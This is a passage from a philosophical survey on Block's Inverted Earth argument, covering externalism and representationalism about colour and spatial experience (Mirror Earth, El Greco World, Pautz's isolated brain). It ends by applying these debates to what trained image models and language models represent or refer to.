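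She therefore also objects that it is circular to define red as the property that typically causes things to look red, because the definition depends on what looking red is. If looking red is representing red, the definition relies on the content it was supposed to explain, and the philosophers Boghossian and Velleman argue that an experience with such a content would attribute no particular property to anything. If looking red is instead having a certain feel, representationalists explain that feel as the representation of red, so they can't also explain red as the cause of the feel. Tye recognised this danger. Lycan insists that a colour is a property an object would have even if it never produced a sensation in anyone.

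The charge of circularity is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a theory of how a word gets its reference need not be a definition of the word. Wikforss (2012), in *Color Terms and Semantic Externalism*, makes this distinction when she discusses Putnam's theory. In that theory, the chemistry of local samples helps determine what "water" refers to, but people can think about water without thinking about samples or chemistry. Similarly, experiences could help determine what "red" refers to without being part of what it means. But a defender who gives this reply still has to explain how the tomato and the plum can look different to the person in the room if her words for them mean the same thing or mean nothing.

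### Letting thought follow experience

If the escape fails, Dretske and Tye need the traveller's thoughts about colour to keep their original content, as her experience does. Macpherson considers two externalist proposals that might achieve this. What a person means by colour words might be fixed by her first language community, or by the things that caused her colour beliefs while she was learning to speak. Both proposals work for a traveller who moves at 15, but not for an infant who moves to Inverted Earth, with lenses, before she has heard any language. Her first community uses "blue" for yellow, and yellow things cause the beliefs she learns to express with the word. On both proposals she means yellow by "blue", but on Tye's theory the sky looks blue to her, so she is wrong about her experience from the moment she can describe it.

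Macpherson thinks only one externalist proposal remains, which is that the content of a thought about colour must come from the content of the experiences that lead someone to form such thoughts, at least when she takes those experiences at face value. (Someone who knows she is wearing tinted glasses may not.) On this proposal, if the sky has always looked blue to the traveller, she has always meant blue by "blue". This moves Dretske and Tye's view to the fourth row of the table, where she is right about her experience and wrong about the sky.

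Macpherson concludes that externalists about experience have to accept this account of colour thought, give up externalism about thought, or give up representationalism. She calls the account a "potentially radical" departure from Putnam and Burge. They argued directly that the content of *thought* is wide, and other philosophers later extended the idea to perception. She says it would be ironic if the idea turned out to apply directly only to perception.

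Speaks thinks she exaggerates how radical this is. Putnam and Burge claimed that the content of some thoughts depends on factors outside the thinker, not that the language community helps fix the content of every thought. So someone can accept what they said about "water" and "arthritis" and still explain colour thought through perception. Speaks adds that Michael Thau raised the same problem about mismatched contents in 2002, when discussing the inverted spectrum.

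Wikforss gives a reason for treating colour words differently from words like "water". She imagines a planet where people apply "red" to tomatoes, fire engines, roses and blood, as we do, and where these things look the same to a visitor from Earth. Scientists then discover that a different physical property of surfaces produces this look. Putnam thought there was no water on Twin Earth, but Wikforss expects most people to deny that this planet lacks red things. Even on Earth, surfaces that reflect light differently can match in colour. The idea of "fool's red" is harder to make sense of than fool's gold. She also argues that people don't defer to others about colour words in the way that Burge's patient defers to his doctor about "arthritis".

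This undermines any argument that relies on "blue" working like "water" or "arthritis", but it doesn't establish that the traveller's word keeps its old meaning. Wikforss points out that Block's case doesn't test whether colour words work like "water", because the sky on Inverted Earth differs from ours in colour as well as in its underlying physics. She thinks the meaning of a colour word depends on the individual speaker, and she doesn't derive colour thought from wide experience.

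Benbaji (2018), in *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth*, argues more directly that neither the traveller's experience nor her colour words shift. Someone who has just arrived on Twin Earth can see the liquid there and so can start thinking about it. But the traveller's lenses prevent her from seeing the colours of the things around her, and Benbaji finds it implausible that time could make up for this. Block could reply that the lenses don't stop her from telling yellow things from blue ones, and that Len's species sees colours well through corneas that do the same thing as her lenses.

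### What it takes to think about a colour

Bain develops the idea that colour thought follows experience, and notes that Evans, John Campbell, John McDowell and Bill Brewer had all defended something like it. On Bain's account, to have the concept *red* is to be able to recognise red things by sight. The concept refers to whatever property this ability lets a person recognise, and the content of her visual experiences determines which property that is.

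Bain's main argument for the account is that nobody can think about a property without some way of knowing which property it is. Often we can rely on other people for this, as the man with arthritis relied on his doctor, but he thinks some concepts must connect us with the world without such help. Colour concepts are good candidates, because experience lets people tell colours apart and recognise them again. He also appeals to the intuition that people blind from birth can't acquire, just by listening to others, the colour concepts that sighted people apply by looking. The concept of water is different, because something could look exactly like water in perfect conditions without being water. Burge and Putnam can therefore still be right about many other concepts.

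The example of blindness also suggests a compromise. Macpherson allows that someone who has never seen colours might still be fluent in colour words. If so, the traveller could use "blue" for two concepts, one from her neighbours, which refers to yellow, and one from her own experience, which refers to blue. "The sky is blue" could be true when "blue" expresses the first concept, and "The sky looks blue" when it expresses the second. But she often reasons from how things look to how they are. The inference "It looks blue, so it is blue" would be invalid, because "blue" would express a different concept in each half.

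Bain uses his account to defend the view that nothing shifts, but he argues that philosophers who think both contents shift need it too, because otherwise the two might shift at different times. Suppose that what the traveller's experience represents depends on its causes over her whole life, so that it shifts when she is about 30, but her words take on her neighbours' meanings when she is 20. For about 10 years, she would wrongly believe that the sky looked yellow to her.

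Bain describes two further cases in which the contents of the traveller's experience and thoughts might stop matching. If Inverted Earth is uninhabited, the causes of her experience change but there is nobody from whom she could pick up new meanings, so perhaps only the content of her experience shifts. If she stays on Earth and speakers of the inverted language secretly replace all her neighbours, perhaps only the content of her thoughts shifts. Bain is more cautious about the second case, because it isn't clear that the newcomers could become her language community without her knowing they had arrived. If thought takes its content from experience, neither kind of mismatch can occur.

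### If both contents shift

Boghossian and Velleman's objection applies to theories on which the content of experience shifts. In *Physicalist Theories of Color* (1991), they start from what people can know about colours just by reflecting on how things look. For example, we know that red and orange are different properties, that they are more similar to each other than either is to blue, and that nothing can be both red and orange all over at once. We also know when things look red to us. Boghossian and Velleman hold that no scientific discovery could count as evidence against any of this.

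They argue that this knowledge would be insecure if causes outside the head determined which property an experience represents. Suppose another property replaced red wherever red occurred, and people's experiences gradually came to represent the new one. Tomatoes would then appear to have a different colour, but nobody could discover this by reflection. People would still know that "red" was the word for whatever colour tomatoes appeared to have, but this is like knowing that whoever is on the throne is the king without being able to tell whether he is the same man as yesterday.

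Boghossian and Velleman describe worse possibilities. Red, orange and yellow experiences might all represent one property, and green, blue and violet experiences another. Some experiences might represent nothing at all. On the theories they criticise, we would have to investigate the causes of our experiences to find out whether red and orange were different colours.

Boghossian and Velleman directed this argument at physicalist theories of colour, not at Block. Bain asks how it bears on the traveller if both her experience and her thoughts have shifted. Everyone who accepts the shift agrees that she is wrong to say the sky looks the same colour as it did on Earth. Boghossian and Velleman infer that she doesn't know what colour it looks now, but they don't fully explain why this follows. Bain suggests three possible reasons.

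**Truth.** As the table shows, if the contents of her experience and her belief have both shifted, her belief about how the sky looks now is true, because she believes that the sky looks yellow and it does. Levine, in *Knowing What It's Like*, accepts a similar defence of externalism about thought. When someone on Earth says that he wants a drink of water, "water" has the same meaning in his report as in the desire he is reporting. So he knows what he wants, even if he has never heard of H2O or Twin Earth.

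Knowledge arguably requires more than true belief. Alvin Goldman held that a person who sees a barn knows it is one only if she could tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. The traveller can't tell her present experience of the sky from the one she had at 15, so perhaps she doesn't know what either is like. Jessica Brown raised this worry about someone who moves to Twin Earth and doesn't notice that her thoughts are now about XYZ instead of water. Blaming her memory doesn't remove the worry, since she might be unable to tell the two thoughts apart even if she had both at once.

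Bain replies that the traveller isn't in this position. At 65 she still has experiences that represent blue and others that represent yellow, and she can easily tell them apart. She will say, for example, that the sky and a banana look quite different. Her trouble with the two skies comes from her memory of the earlier one. Bain's reply assumes that people tell colour experiences apart by their content. He thinks that Block, who says they do it by qualia, is more vulnerable to the objection.

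To think about a colour, the traveller has to know which property it is. If the content of her experience can change without any change she could notice, it is hard to see how she could learn from that experience which property blue is. The same would then be true of everyone, whether or not they had travelled. Bain accepts this as an objection to Block, who holds that content is not part of the feel. A representationalist says that the feel changes whenever the content does, so the colour is part of what the experience is like. But the traveller still doesn't notice the change, and the representationalist has to explain this by saying that her memory is faulty.

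Levine finds a weakness in the reply about discrimination. He grants that people need not know exactly what determines the content of their experiences, but insists that when two simultaneous experiences seem clearly different and nothing in the head has gone wrong, no fact about the outside world could show that they feel the same. Two thoughts can differ despite having the same content, because the mind can represent that content in different ways. Oedipus can be sure that his thought about Jocasta differs from his thought about his mother, even though both are about the same woman. Strong representationalists can't say this about the feel of experience, since they identify that feel with content alone.

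Levine imagines a creature with an eye on each side of its head, which moves back and forth along a track and can never turn round. Each eye sees half of its world, and the visual system behind one eye is inverted relative to the other. Red things therefore look one colour to it through one eye and a different colour through the other. Levine sees no reason to say that only one eye represents the colour correctly, and he thinks that if the creature learned that the colour was the same, it wouldn't conclude that its two experiences felt alike. Unlike the four-eyed traveller, whose two experiences seemed the same but differed in content, this creature has experiences that seem different but have the same content. A strong representationalist has to say that they don't really differ in colour character.

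Macpherson's room causes similar trouble for anyone who combines representationalism with the typical-cause theory. After enough years there, things of every colour have equally often caused the kind of experience the person has of the tomato, and likewise the kind she has of the plum. The two experiences then have the same colour content, or none. Yet when she puts the tomato and the plum side by side, she can say at once that they look different. Bain's reply depended on the traveller's experiences differing in content, and the room removes that difference although the person can still sort things. Tye's later theory avoids this result because it defines the content of her experiences by what would cause them without the lenses, but it doesn't help with Levine's creature, whose eyes have no lenses to remove.

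### The price of being right about how things look

A representationalist who wants the traveller to make as few mistakes as possible about her experience should say that neither content shifts. She is then right about how the sky looks, how it looked when she was a girl, and whether the two are alike. If both contents shift, she is right about the present but wrong about the past.

Dretske and Tye already accept that the traveller's experience misrepresents colours, but on the view that nothing shifts, her beliefs about them are false too. When she orders "blue paint" for her picture of the sky, she is asking for blue. The shop sends yellow, which looks blue to her through the lenses, so she is delighted with it. The shop has misunderstood her, and neither of them will ever find out. The infant who grew up on Inverted Earth is in the same position, although she learned every colour word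 she knows from people who use it differently. Someone who finds this incredible has a reason to think that the traveller's words, at least, have shifted in meaning.

Block's view avoids this consequence. In his view, the traveller's beliefs about the sky are true, and her only mistake about her experience is to think that it represents the same colour as it did on Earth. Since Block doesn't regard this as a mistake about what either experience is like, his position passes the test of self-knowledge at least as well as the view that nothing shifts. But it passes only if the traveller can know how her experience feels without relying on its content, and she can't do that by Evans's method.

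## Does the argument work for space as well as colour?

Colour may be a special case. Since the seventeenth century, many philosophers have doubted that objects have colours as people see them. That doubt makes it easier to believe that the feel of seeing blue could go with different physical properties on different planets. But as Pautz points out in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, nearly everyone thinks objects really have the spatial properties they appear to have, such as shape, size and position.

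Space also matters more to action than colour does. The traveller can see a yellow sky as blue for 50 years without harm, but someone who sees a doorway a metre to the left of where it is will walk into the wall. If feel and content can vary independently even in spatial experience, representationalists can't attribute the result to something odd about colour. Otherwise, Inverted Earth may show less about experience in general than it seems to.

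### Round plates and square movements

Colin McGinn described a spatial Inverted Earth in *Mental Content* (1989), a year before Block's paper. On Earth, square things put a man into a certain brain state. On another planet, things of a different shape put his duplicate into the same state. McGinn used the example against strong externalism about perception, which implies that the two men see different shapes. In 1997 Martin Davies adapted it to support externalism.

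Duplicates send the same commands to their muscles, but the resulting movements depend on the planet, so one example can support both sides. Suppose the duplicate tries to run a finger along the edge of one of his round plates. If his finger moves in a square and keeps leaving the rim, it is natural to say that the plate looks square to him and that he is wrong. But if strange forces on his planet bend the movement, his finger may follow the rim all the way round. His brain state then helps him trace round things successfully, and it is much more tempting to say that it represents roundness.

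If the state still represents a square, the typical-cause theory is wrong about shape, and the first premise of Block's colour argument has no spatial counterpart. If it represents something round, the premise has a counterpart, but Block would still need to show that the plates feel the same to both men. So neither answer helps him or his opponents much by itself.

It is also hard to keep the two men alike. When the duplicate's finger leaves the rim, he stops feeling the plate, and from then on his brain differs from that of the man on Earth. For this kind of reason, Susan Hurley and Erik Myin doubt that what goes on inside a perceiver could stay the same while the environment varied so much. What people perceive affects how they move, which affects what they perceive next. The traveller's lenses solve this problem for colour, since the light from everything she looks at or picks up passes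 through them, but nothing so simple would work for shape.

This doubt counts against everyone who argues from duplicates in different surroundings, including Davies as well as Block. The best answer is to choose a spatial change regular enough to cancel completely. Chalmers, in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, imagines a planet where left and right are reversed, and where everyone has had devices since birth that reverse them again in signals from the senses and to the muscles. A man who reaches for a cup then gets the feedback he would have got on Earth. Chalmers admits that some differences would remain, since a brain surgeon, for example, would reach the brain without going through the devices.

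### Mirror Earth

In *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*, Cutter does without the devices by making the people mirror images too. On Mirror Earth, hearts are on the right, screws tighten anticlockwise and English is written from right to left. A woman on Earth and her mirror twin are each staring at a black screen when a flash appears, on the left for the woman and on the right for her twin.

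Many people's first thought is that the twin's experience is like the one the woman would have had if the flash had been on her right. Cutter argues that the two experiences in fact feel exactly the same. This conflicts with three claims, each of which is very plausible:

- **Symmetry:** Either both experiences are accurate or neither is.
- **Accuracy:** The woman's experience is accurate.
- **Link between feel and content:** If anyone has an experience that feels exactly like the woman's, it is accurate only if there is a flash on that person's left.

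Suppose the experiences feel the same. The woman's is accurate, so by symmetry her twin's is accurate too. By the link, the twin's experience can be accurate only if there is a flash on her left, but the flash is on her right. So either the experiences feel different or at least one of the three claims is false.

Cutter argues from geometry that they feel the same. Sliding a "b" around the page will never make it coincide with a "d", but picking up the "d" and turning it over would let you lay it on top of the "b". In four-dimensional space, a left hand could come to match a right hand in a similar way. Three dimensions would be enough if space were twisted like a Möbius strip, because a left glove that travelled far enough would come back as a right glove. Moving something presumably doesn't change what it is like in itself, so Cutter concludes that left and right hands differ only in their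 relations to other things, such as which gloves fit them. Most philosophers of physics agree.

If so, the woman and her twin are physical duplicates in duplicate surroundings. Philosophers who think phenomenal character is narrow then have to say that the twins' experiences feel the same. Most who think it is wide have to say so too, since the surroundings also match. Dretske can't appeal to a difference in the twins' ancestry, because their ancestors were also mirror images of each other.

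Cutter doubts that Dretske or Tye can explain why the twins' experiences feel different by saying that one represents left and the other right. He compares the word "left" with the word "Australian". When the woman calls someone Australian, she means that he comes from Australia, while her twin means that he comes from the Australia on Mirror Earth. The two contents differ only in which particular things they concern. If left and right hands are alike in themselves, the contents of the twins' experiences also differ only in this way, and Cutter doubts that a difference of this kind could change what it is like to see a flash.

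An exact mirror image of Earth might break the laws of nature, because some radioactive atoms, such as cobalt-60, decay in a way that distinguishes left from right. Cutter answers that an approximate mirror image would be enough, unless microscopic differences can change how an experience feels or whether it is accurate. The same answer works for dualists, who usually think that laws connect experiences with brains, even though they may not accept that physical duplicates must have the same experiences.

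### Which claim should go?

Symmetry is the hardest of the three to give up. Suppose the universe has two mirror-image halves, with one twin in each. Then nothing about the twins or their surroundings could explain why one was right and the other wrong.

Someone who gives up accuracy has to say that visual experience is inaccurate whenever it presents something as on the left or right. Cutter makes this easier to accept by borrowing Chalmers's idea, developed for colour, that an experience has two layers of content. In one layer, the woman's experience attributes to the flash a primitive kind of leftness that nothing in the actual world has. In the other, it accurately attributes the ordinary relation that usually causes such experiences.

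The remaining option is to give up the link. A simple way to do so is to extend Block's view of colour and say that the same feel goes with left in the woman and right in her twin because different things usually cause it in each of them. Representationalists have tried to reject the link without adopting Block's view. One suggestion is that the woman's experience represents the flash as nearer to the hand with her wedding ring. Her twin wears a ring on the other hand, so the same content is accurate for both. Cutter replies that a flash on the left would feel different from a flash on the right even to someone whose body was as symmetrical as possible, and that people aren't aware of their hearts or their freckles every time they see a flash.

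Shoemaker's appearance properties do better, because both experiences are accurate if they represent the flash as standing in whatever relation produces this feel in the viewer. But if one thing looks like a left hand and another looks like a right hand, it seems to follow that their physical shapes are opposite. Cutter finds it hard to see why this should follow if the properties people see are only tendencies to produce experiences.

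Cutter concludes that either the feel of an experience is to some degree independent of its content, or the spatial properties that perception presents are mind-dependent or illusory. Cutter defended representationalism and the mind-independence of these properties in earlier work, and now tentatively prefers the view that they are illusory.

Mirror Earth therefore helps Block against Dretske and Tye, who want to combine representationalism with the view that people see objective features of the world. It is also harder to answer than Inverted Earth, because it doesn't depend on a typical-cause theory, on a change of content over 50 years or on anybody's memory. But representationalists can accept the whole argument if they treat seen space as many philosophers already treat seen colour.

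They can also resist it by questioning whether left and right feel different at all. The woman will say they obviously do. Chalmers asks us to imagine someone whose entire experience is the reverse of hers, including his memories, his better hand and the direction he reads in. If being him feels no different from being her, then left and right have no feel of their own, only different associations. Chalmers tentatively accepts this conclusion, though he thinks red and green do differ in feel.

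On this view, both twins' experiences of the flash represent it only as being on one side. Cutter finds that incredible, and also finds it odd that if the woman saw a flash and wrongly believed it was on her left, her belief would be false but her experience would be accurate. Chalmers has a better answer to the objection that a flash on one side followed by a flash on the other feels like a change. He says that the second flash seems to be on a different side from the first, but that the whole sequence would have felt the same if the sides had been exchanged. If Chalmers is right, Mirror Earth doesn't help Block or his opponents, since the twins' experiences have the same feel and the same content.

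### Doubled and stretched worlds

Chalmers asks more broadly whether a person could be under an illusion about space all her life. For example, everything that seems to be on her left might be on her right, everything might be twice as big as it looks, or everything that looks square might be twice as long as it is wide. For each case, he describes a planet where things are that way and asks whether its inhabitants are mistaken.

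| Planet | Difference from Earth | What an inhabitant says | Content the twins might share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror Earth | Left and right are reversed | "On my left", of something on her right | Being on one side |
| Doubled Earth | Everything is twice as big | "One metre", of a two-metre stick | Size relative to other things |
| El Greco World | Everything is twice as long in one direction | "Square", of a 2:1 rectangle | Perhaps being square by local standards |

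Chalmers thinks none of them is mistaken. "Left" refers to whatever relation normally causes a certain kind of experience in the speaker, and "one metre" and "square" work the same way. He calls this spatial functionalism. It is a theory of how words and experiences come to be about spatial properties, not a theory of what mental states are. If it is correct, these lifelong illusions are impossible, because an experience represents whatever normally causes it.

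The image on the human retina is upside down, and evolution could also have reversed left and right somewhere between the senses and the brain. If such a reversal were enough to produce an illusion, nobody could be sure which side her own left hand was on. This is one reason to believe that a reversal alone does not produce an illusion.

Doubled Earth, which Chalmers takes from Brad Thompson, is the least troublesome of the three cases for representationalists. They can say that vision represents only how big things are relative to one another and to the viewer's body. A stick that reaches a man's waist on Earth has a counterpart that reaches his twin's waist on Doubled Earth, so the two men's experiences can have the same content as well as the same feel. Cutter favours this answer, on which the case helps neither side.

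El Greco World, which Hurley introduced, is more difficult because stretching changes the proportions within each object. Its laws of motion differ from ours so that events there unfold just as they do here. Suppose a man on Earth turns a square tile through 90 degrees. His twin starts with a tile that is 2 units wide and 1 unit high. As it turns, its sides gradually become equal, until at 45 degrees it is a diamond, and by the end it is again 2 units wide and 1 unit high. It fits into the same hole as before, and the twin, whose body and ruler have been stretching and shrinking in the same way, says it is square.

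People are less sure whether he is right than they are about the other two planets, and many are tempted to say that he is seeing a rectangle as a square. Chalmers supports his own answer with an example from special relativity. An object that moves past an observer at speed *v* is shorter in the direction of travel by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At 0.87 times the speed of light, it is about half as long. Suppose a duplicate of Earth is passing ours at that speed. Albert, at our North Pole, is looking at a square, and his twin is looking at what Albert would call a 2:1 rectangle. But the twin can say the same about Albert's square. Physics doesn't single out either planet as the one at rest, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them was seeing accurately.

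A representationalist can answer that both experiences represent the same property, being square as measured by someone moving with the object. Chalmers replies that this isn't what "square" means, since physicists say a square stops being square when it speeds up. He adds that seeing a fast-moving object as squashed would then be an illusion, contrary to the usual understanding of relativity. His first point is about an English word, and what vision represents may be different. His second is about a sight no human has ever seen, so it isn't strong evidence about what ordinary vision represents. Albert's case is therefore less of a threat to representationalism than El Greco World, which is possible only if the laws of nature could be different.

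If spatial functionalism is right about El Greco World, Block can establish a spatial version of his first premise. He would also need the two men's experiences of the tile to feel the same. An externalist can deny this and say that the tile looks oblong to the twin. Chalmers objects that the twin treats all four sides alike in everything he does and says, which would be odd if two of them looked twice as long as the others. This objection makes the externalist's answer unattractive but doesn't refute it, for much the same reasons as in the colour case.

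Chalmers doesn't completely separate feel from spatial content. He thinks experiences of squares also present a perfect squareness, which nothing in our relativistic world has. So even if El Greco World shows that the feel of seeing a square can go with different physical shapes, there could still be a kind of shape content that never varies.

### A brain that has never met a tomato

Pautz thinks that the feel of some visual experiences determines the shape they represent. Suppose the tomatoes on another planet are ellipsoids but give the inhabitants the same experience that round tomatoes give us. According to Pautz, the inhabitants still have an experience of something round. Either they are under a slight illusion, or no tomato, on their planet or ours, has the roundness that people experience. Either way, the usual cause of the experience does not determine its content, whereas Block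 says that it does for colour.

This leads to a puzzle for anyone who thinks that character is narrow. Imagine that part of a brain comes into existence by chance, with no body or ancestors. For five minutes it is in the same state as the brain of a woman who is looking at a tomato. If character is narrow, it has the same experience she does. Pautz argues that this experience must be an experience of something round. It couldn't, for example, be an experience of a triangle moving to the right. So the isolated brain represents roundness, and the puzzle is to explain how it can do so when no round thing has ever affected it.

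Pautz considers several possible explanations:

- **Causes.** Nothing normally causes the brain's state, and there is no normal way to connect it to the world. With suitable wiring, round things would cause the state, but with different wiring triangles would.
- **Behaviour.** The brain can't reach for anything, draw a circle or say "round". The same state could also produce quite different behaviour in another kind of body.
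- **A list.** Perhaps representing a property is simply being in one of the brain states on a long list that pairs each state with a property. But many such lists would agree about human beings and disagree about aliens. Nothing would make one of them correct, so there would be no fact about whether an alien was experiencing a shape or something else entirely.

Pautz concludes that if character is narrow, the relation between a subject and the properties she experiences can't reduce to anything physical, so he treats the relation as basic. He tries to make it less mysterious by suggesting that brain states *ground* it, meaning that they make it hold without being identical to it. Similarly, an object's mass might ground its relation to a certain number of grams.

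The puzzle lends some support to Dretske and Tye, who avoid it by denying that the isolated brain has any experience. Their theories of content also explain why a normal brain state represents roundness. Pautz thinks this is the best argument for phenomenal externalism. If it works for shape, it is natural to extend it to colour.

But he thinks there is a stronger argument in the other direction, starting with colour. Seeing blue is more like seeing purple than like seeing green, but blue surfaces reflect light, if anything, more like green surfaces than purple ones. Patterns of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, do match the similarities that people experience. This suggests that the brain does much to determine how colours feel, and it is natural to extend the conclusion to shape. Each argument starts from the kind of property that suits it best, so we need to settle which extension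 is legitimate before treating either space or colour as the typical case.

### Block's replies

Block replied to Chalmers and Pautz in *Blockheads!* (2019), alongside their essays. In the volume's *Introduction*, Pautz and Stoljar quote Block's concession to Chalmers that there is "an element of truth in shape primitivism", the view that any experience with the feel of seeing a circle must present something as circular. Block's reply to Pautz, *Arguments Pro and Con on Adam Pautz's External Directedness Principle*, concerns the principle that the tomato experience must be of something round. According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block is open to the idea that some visual experiences have the same spatial content in every possible case.

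Block calls his position "weak representationism", but it differs from the weak representationalism that Inverted Earth threatens. On that view, experiences with the same content must have the same feel, whereas Block concedes that some experiences with the same feel must have the same spatial content. He can concede this and keep his argument about colour, which needs only one case in which feel or content changes without the other. But if the feel of seeing a circle guarantees that an experience represents a circle, no journey could make an experience with that feel represent a square. The argument would then work for colour but fail for at least some shapes.

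The concession also raises Pautz's puzzle for Block. Block has said that a brain in a vat with the right activity would have our experiences and would be "tricked". If so, its experience presumably represents something that isn't there. Pautz and Stoljar point out that neither the usual causes of its state nor the behaviour it produces could explain this representation. Block wants a biological account of experience, so he needs another explanation of how a brain state can be about roundness.

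Treating shape and colour differently creates a further problem. When the woman looks at a tomato, redness seems to fill a round area. On Block's view, her experience represents the roundness, but the reddish quality is mental paint, which belongs to a brain state that isn't round. He therefore needs to explain why the quality seems to fill the round area. Block is willing to say that the mind "projects" its qualities onto the world, but this describes the appearance without explaining it.

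Papineau avoids the problem by treating shape as he treats colour. He says of seeing a yellow ball to the left of a red cube that "the relation that I am aware of is not itself a spatial relation" (quoted in Pautz's *An Argument Against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*). On this view, the isolated brain needn't represent roundness, and a spatial Inverted Earth could work just as the original does. But Papineau has to deny that when people look at the ball and the cube, the leftness they are aware of is a way of being arranged in space, which is hard to believe.

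## What follows for artificial systems whose content is fixed by training?

The subjects of these thought experiments either evolved or, like Swampman and Pautz's isolated brain, came into existence by chance. An artificial neural network is a program with a different sort of history. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts during training so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Philosophers have to imagine two people who are alike down to the last molecule, but anyone who has a network's weights can make an exact copy of it.

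### A tomato sorter with the colours swapped

An invented example shows how Block's argument applies to such a system. Engineers train an image model on ordinary photographs of tomatoes, which people have labelled after looking at the fruit. The model receives each point in a photograph as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Whenever a photograph shows a red tomato, a certain pattern of activity occurs inside the model, and the model outputs the word "red".

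The engineers then freeze the model's weights, so that nothing it processes can change them, and install it on a farm where red and green are swapped. The camera there records a point on a ripe tomato as (40, 200, 30), instead of the (200, 40, 30) it would record on an ordinary farm. A filter between the camera and the model swaps the first two numbers back, so everything inside the model is just as it would be on an ordinary farm.

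The theories of content disagree about what the "red" pattern represents when green tomatoes cause it.

| Theory | First day on the farm | Years later, weights still frozen | Reason for the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical-cause | Red | Green | Green tomatoes now usually cause the pattern |
| Teleological | Red | Red | Training gave the pattern the function of indicating red |
| Optimal-conditions | Red | Red | Red tomatoes would cause the pattern without the filter |

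These answers assume that the pattern represents the colour of tomatoes. If it represents only a high first number in the image, it represents the same thing on both farms. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on images is not enough to connect a model's internal states with things in the world. In a 2026 post about the paper's final version, they add that a model needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. The sorter plausibly has such a history, because its training rewarded agreement with people who had looked at the fruit. A model that had only learned to fill in missing patches of photographs would be a weaker case.

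On the typical-cause theory, the content changes even though the model's weights stay the same. If the model processed a million red tomatoes in training and processes 10,000 green ones a day on the farm, it will have processed equal numbers of each after 100 days. Bain's suggestion that content is vague at such a midpoint is easy to accept here, because nobody has to explain how a tomato looks to the model.

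Unlike the traveller, a trained model can be copied, which makes it unclear whether content belongs to each running copy or to the weights the copies share. Suppose nine copies of the model work on ordinary farms and a tenth works on the swapped one. If content belongs to each copy, the tenth copy's pattern comes to represent green. If it belongs to the shared weights, the pattern still represents red in all ten, because red tomatoes remain its usual cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a similar question about systems that combine a language model with memory and other software, where content might belong to the model, to one component or to the whole system.

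On the optimal-conditions theory, the filter must count as interference. But some widely used image software stores colour values in the order blue, green, red, so programs routinely reorder them before passing an image to a model. Nobody would say that this reordering interferes with the model's vision. The natural explanation is that it restores the order used in training, whereas the filter on the farm disguises the colours of the fruit. That explanation relies on the model's history, much as Tye had to rely on evolution to explain why cataracts interfere with sight.

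### If the model goes on learning

If the engineers unfreeze the weights and let the farm workers correct the model, the result depends on which language the workers speak. If they speak ordinary English, they label the green tomatoes "green", and the model gets every one wrong until its weights change. This retraining may well change the model's content, but it also changes its internal organisation. Like Harman's lens wearer, the model has to adapt, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of its surroundings on its content.

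If the workers speak a language in which "red" means green, they label the green tomatoes "red". The model's answers then match theirs, just as they would match an English speaker's on an ordinary farm. Two copies of the model, one trained on each farm with matching photographs and corrections, would have identical weights at every step. Yet training would have rewarded one copy for a correlation with red tomatoes and the other for one with green tomatoes. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, some prominent theories of content allow learning alone to give a state its function. A teleological theorist who accepts that learning can do this should say that the pattern in the copy trained on green tomatoes comes to represent green.

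If the model makes no mistakes, the corrections may hardly alter its weights. The pattern could still acquire a new function, because it survives further training by indicating something that matters to success. If the weights were frozen, the pattern would survive no matter what it indicated. Even then, a farmer might keep this model and discard others because it sorts his tomatoes well. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that the choices people make in designing artefacts may be a kind of selection. If the farmer's choice counts, then according to the teleological theory, what the pattern represents could change from red to green without further training.

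Some networks have a division that resembles Dretske's distinction between evolved and learned functions. Engineers often train a large component to process images, freeze it, and then train a small component to turn its activity into words. The large component is like the pointer on Dretske's kitchen scale, and the small one is like the label. If only the small component keeps learning among the farm workers, the output "red" could come to mean green while the pattern in the large component still represents red.

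The resemblance is limited, because engineers decide which component to freeze and can change their minds. It is also unclear whether training is more like evolution or like an individual's learning. If it is like learning, none of the network's states belongs to a built-in system, so none meets Dretske's condition for being an experience. If it is like evolution, the network can have a built-in system, but further training would then count as further evolution and could change the functions of its states within days. Either way, Dretske's reason for saying that the traveller's visual content stays fixed doesn't apply to a network that keeps learning.

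### What language models refer to

Most of the philosophical work concerns language models, which learn to predict the next word in large collections of text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use the ideas of Putnam and the American philosopher Saul Kripke to answer the common objection that such a model receives only strings of symbols, so nothing could connect its words with the world. They imagine a student, Luke, who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except a false sentence he has read, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything.

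In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Luke has no experience of Peano, no ability to recognise him and no accurate information about him. His word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model's lack of experience doesn't prevent its words from referring, since the strings it receives also have histories of use. Whether its words do refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community, which they leave open, partly because membership may require an implicit intention to use words as others do.

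*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the opposite answer. Many expressions have several possible meanings, and the paper argues that a speaker's intentions and other attitudes must settle which one is correct, and that language models lack the required attitudes. Mandelkern and Linzen would reply that an intention to refer to whatever the community refers to might be enough, and that children have this intention without being able to describe it. The dispute is then about whether a model can have even this minimal intention.

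In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024; first published 2021) also use externalism to argue that people and artificial systems could share concepts. They think that a system's content depends on its environment and social setting as well as its computations. But they consider existing versions of externalism too closely modelled on human beings. Artificial systems did not evolve, for instance, so a theory that ties content to evolution needs revision to apply to them. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard versions may work as they are.

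In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers describes a pair of thinkers who can use language but have no other senses. They are physically identical, but one lives on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, so they use "water" to refer to different liquids, as Putnam's Oscars do. Chalmers says that if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why their reference couldn't depend on their surroundings in the same way. He doesn't claim that language models can think.

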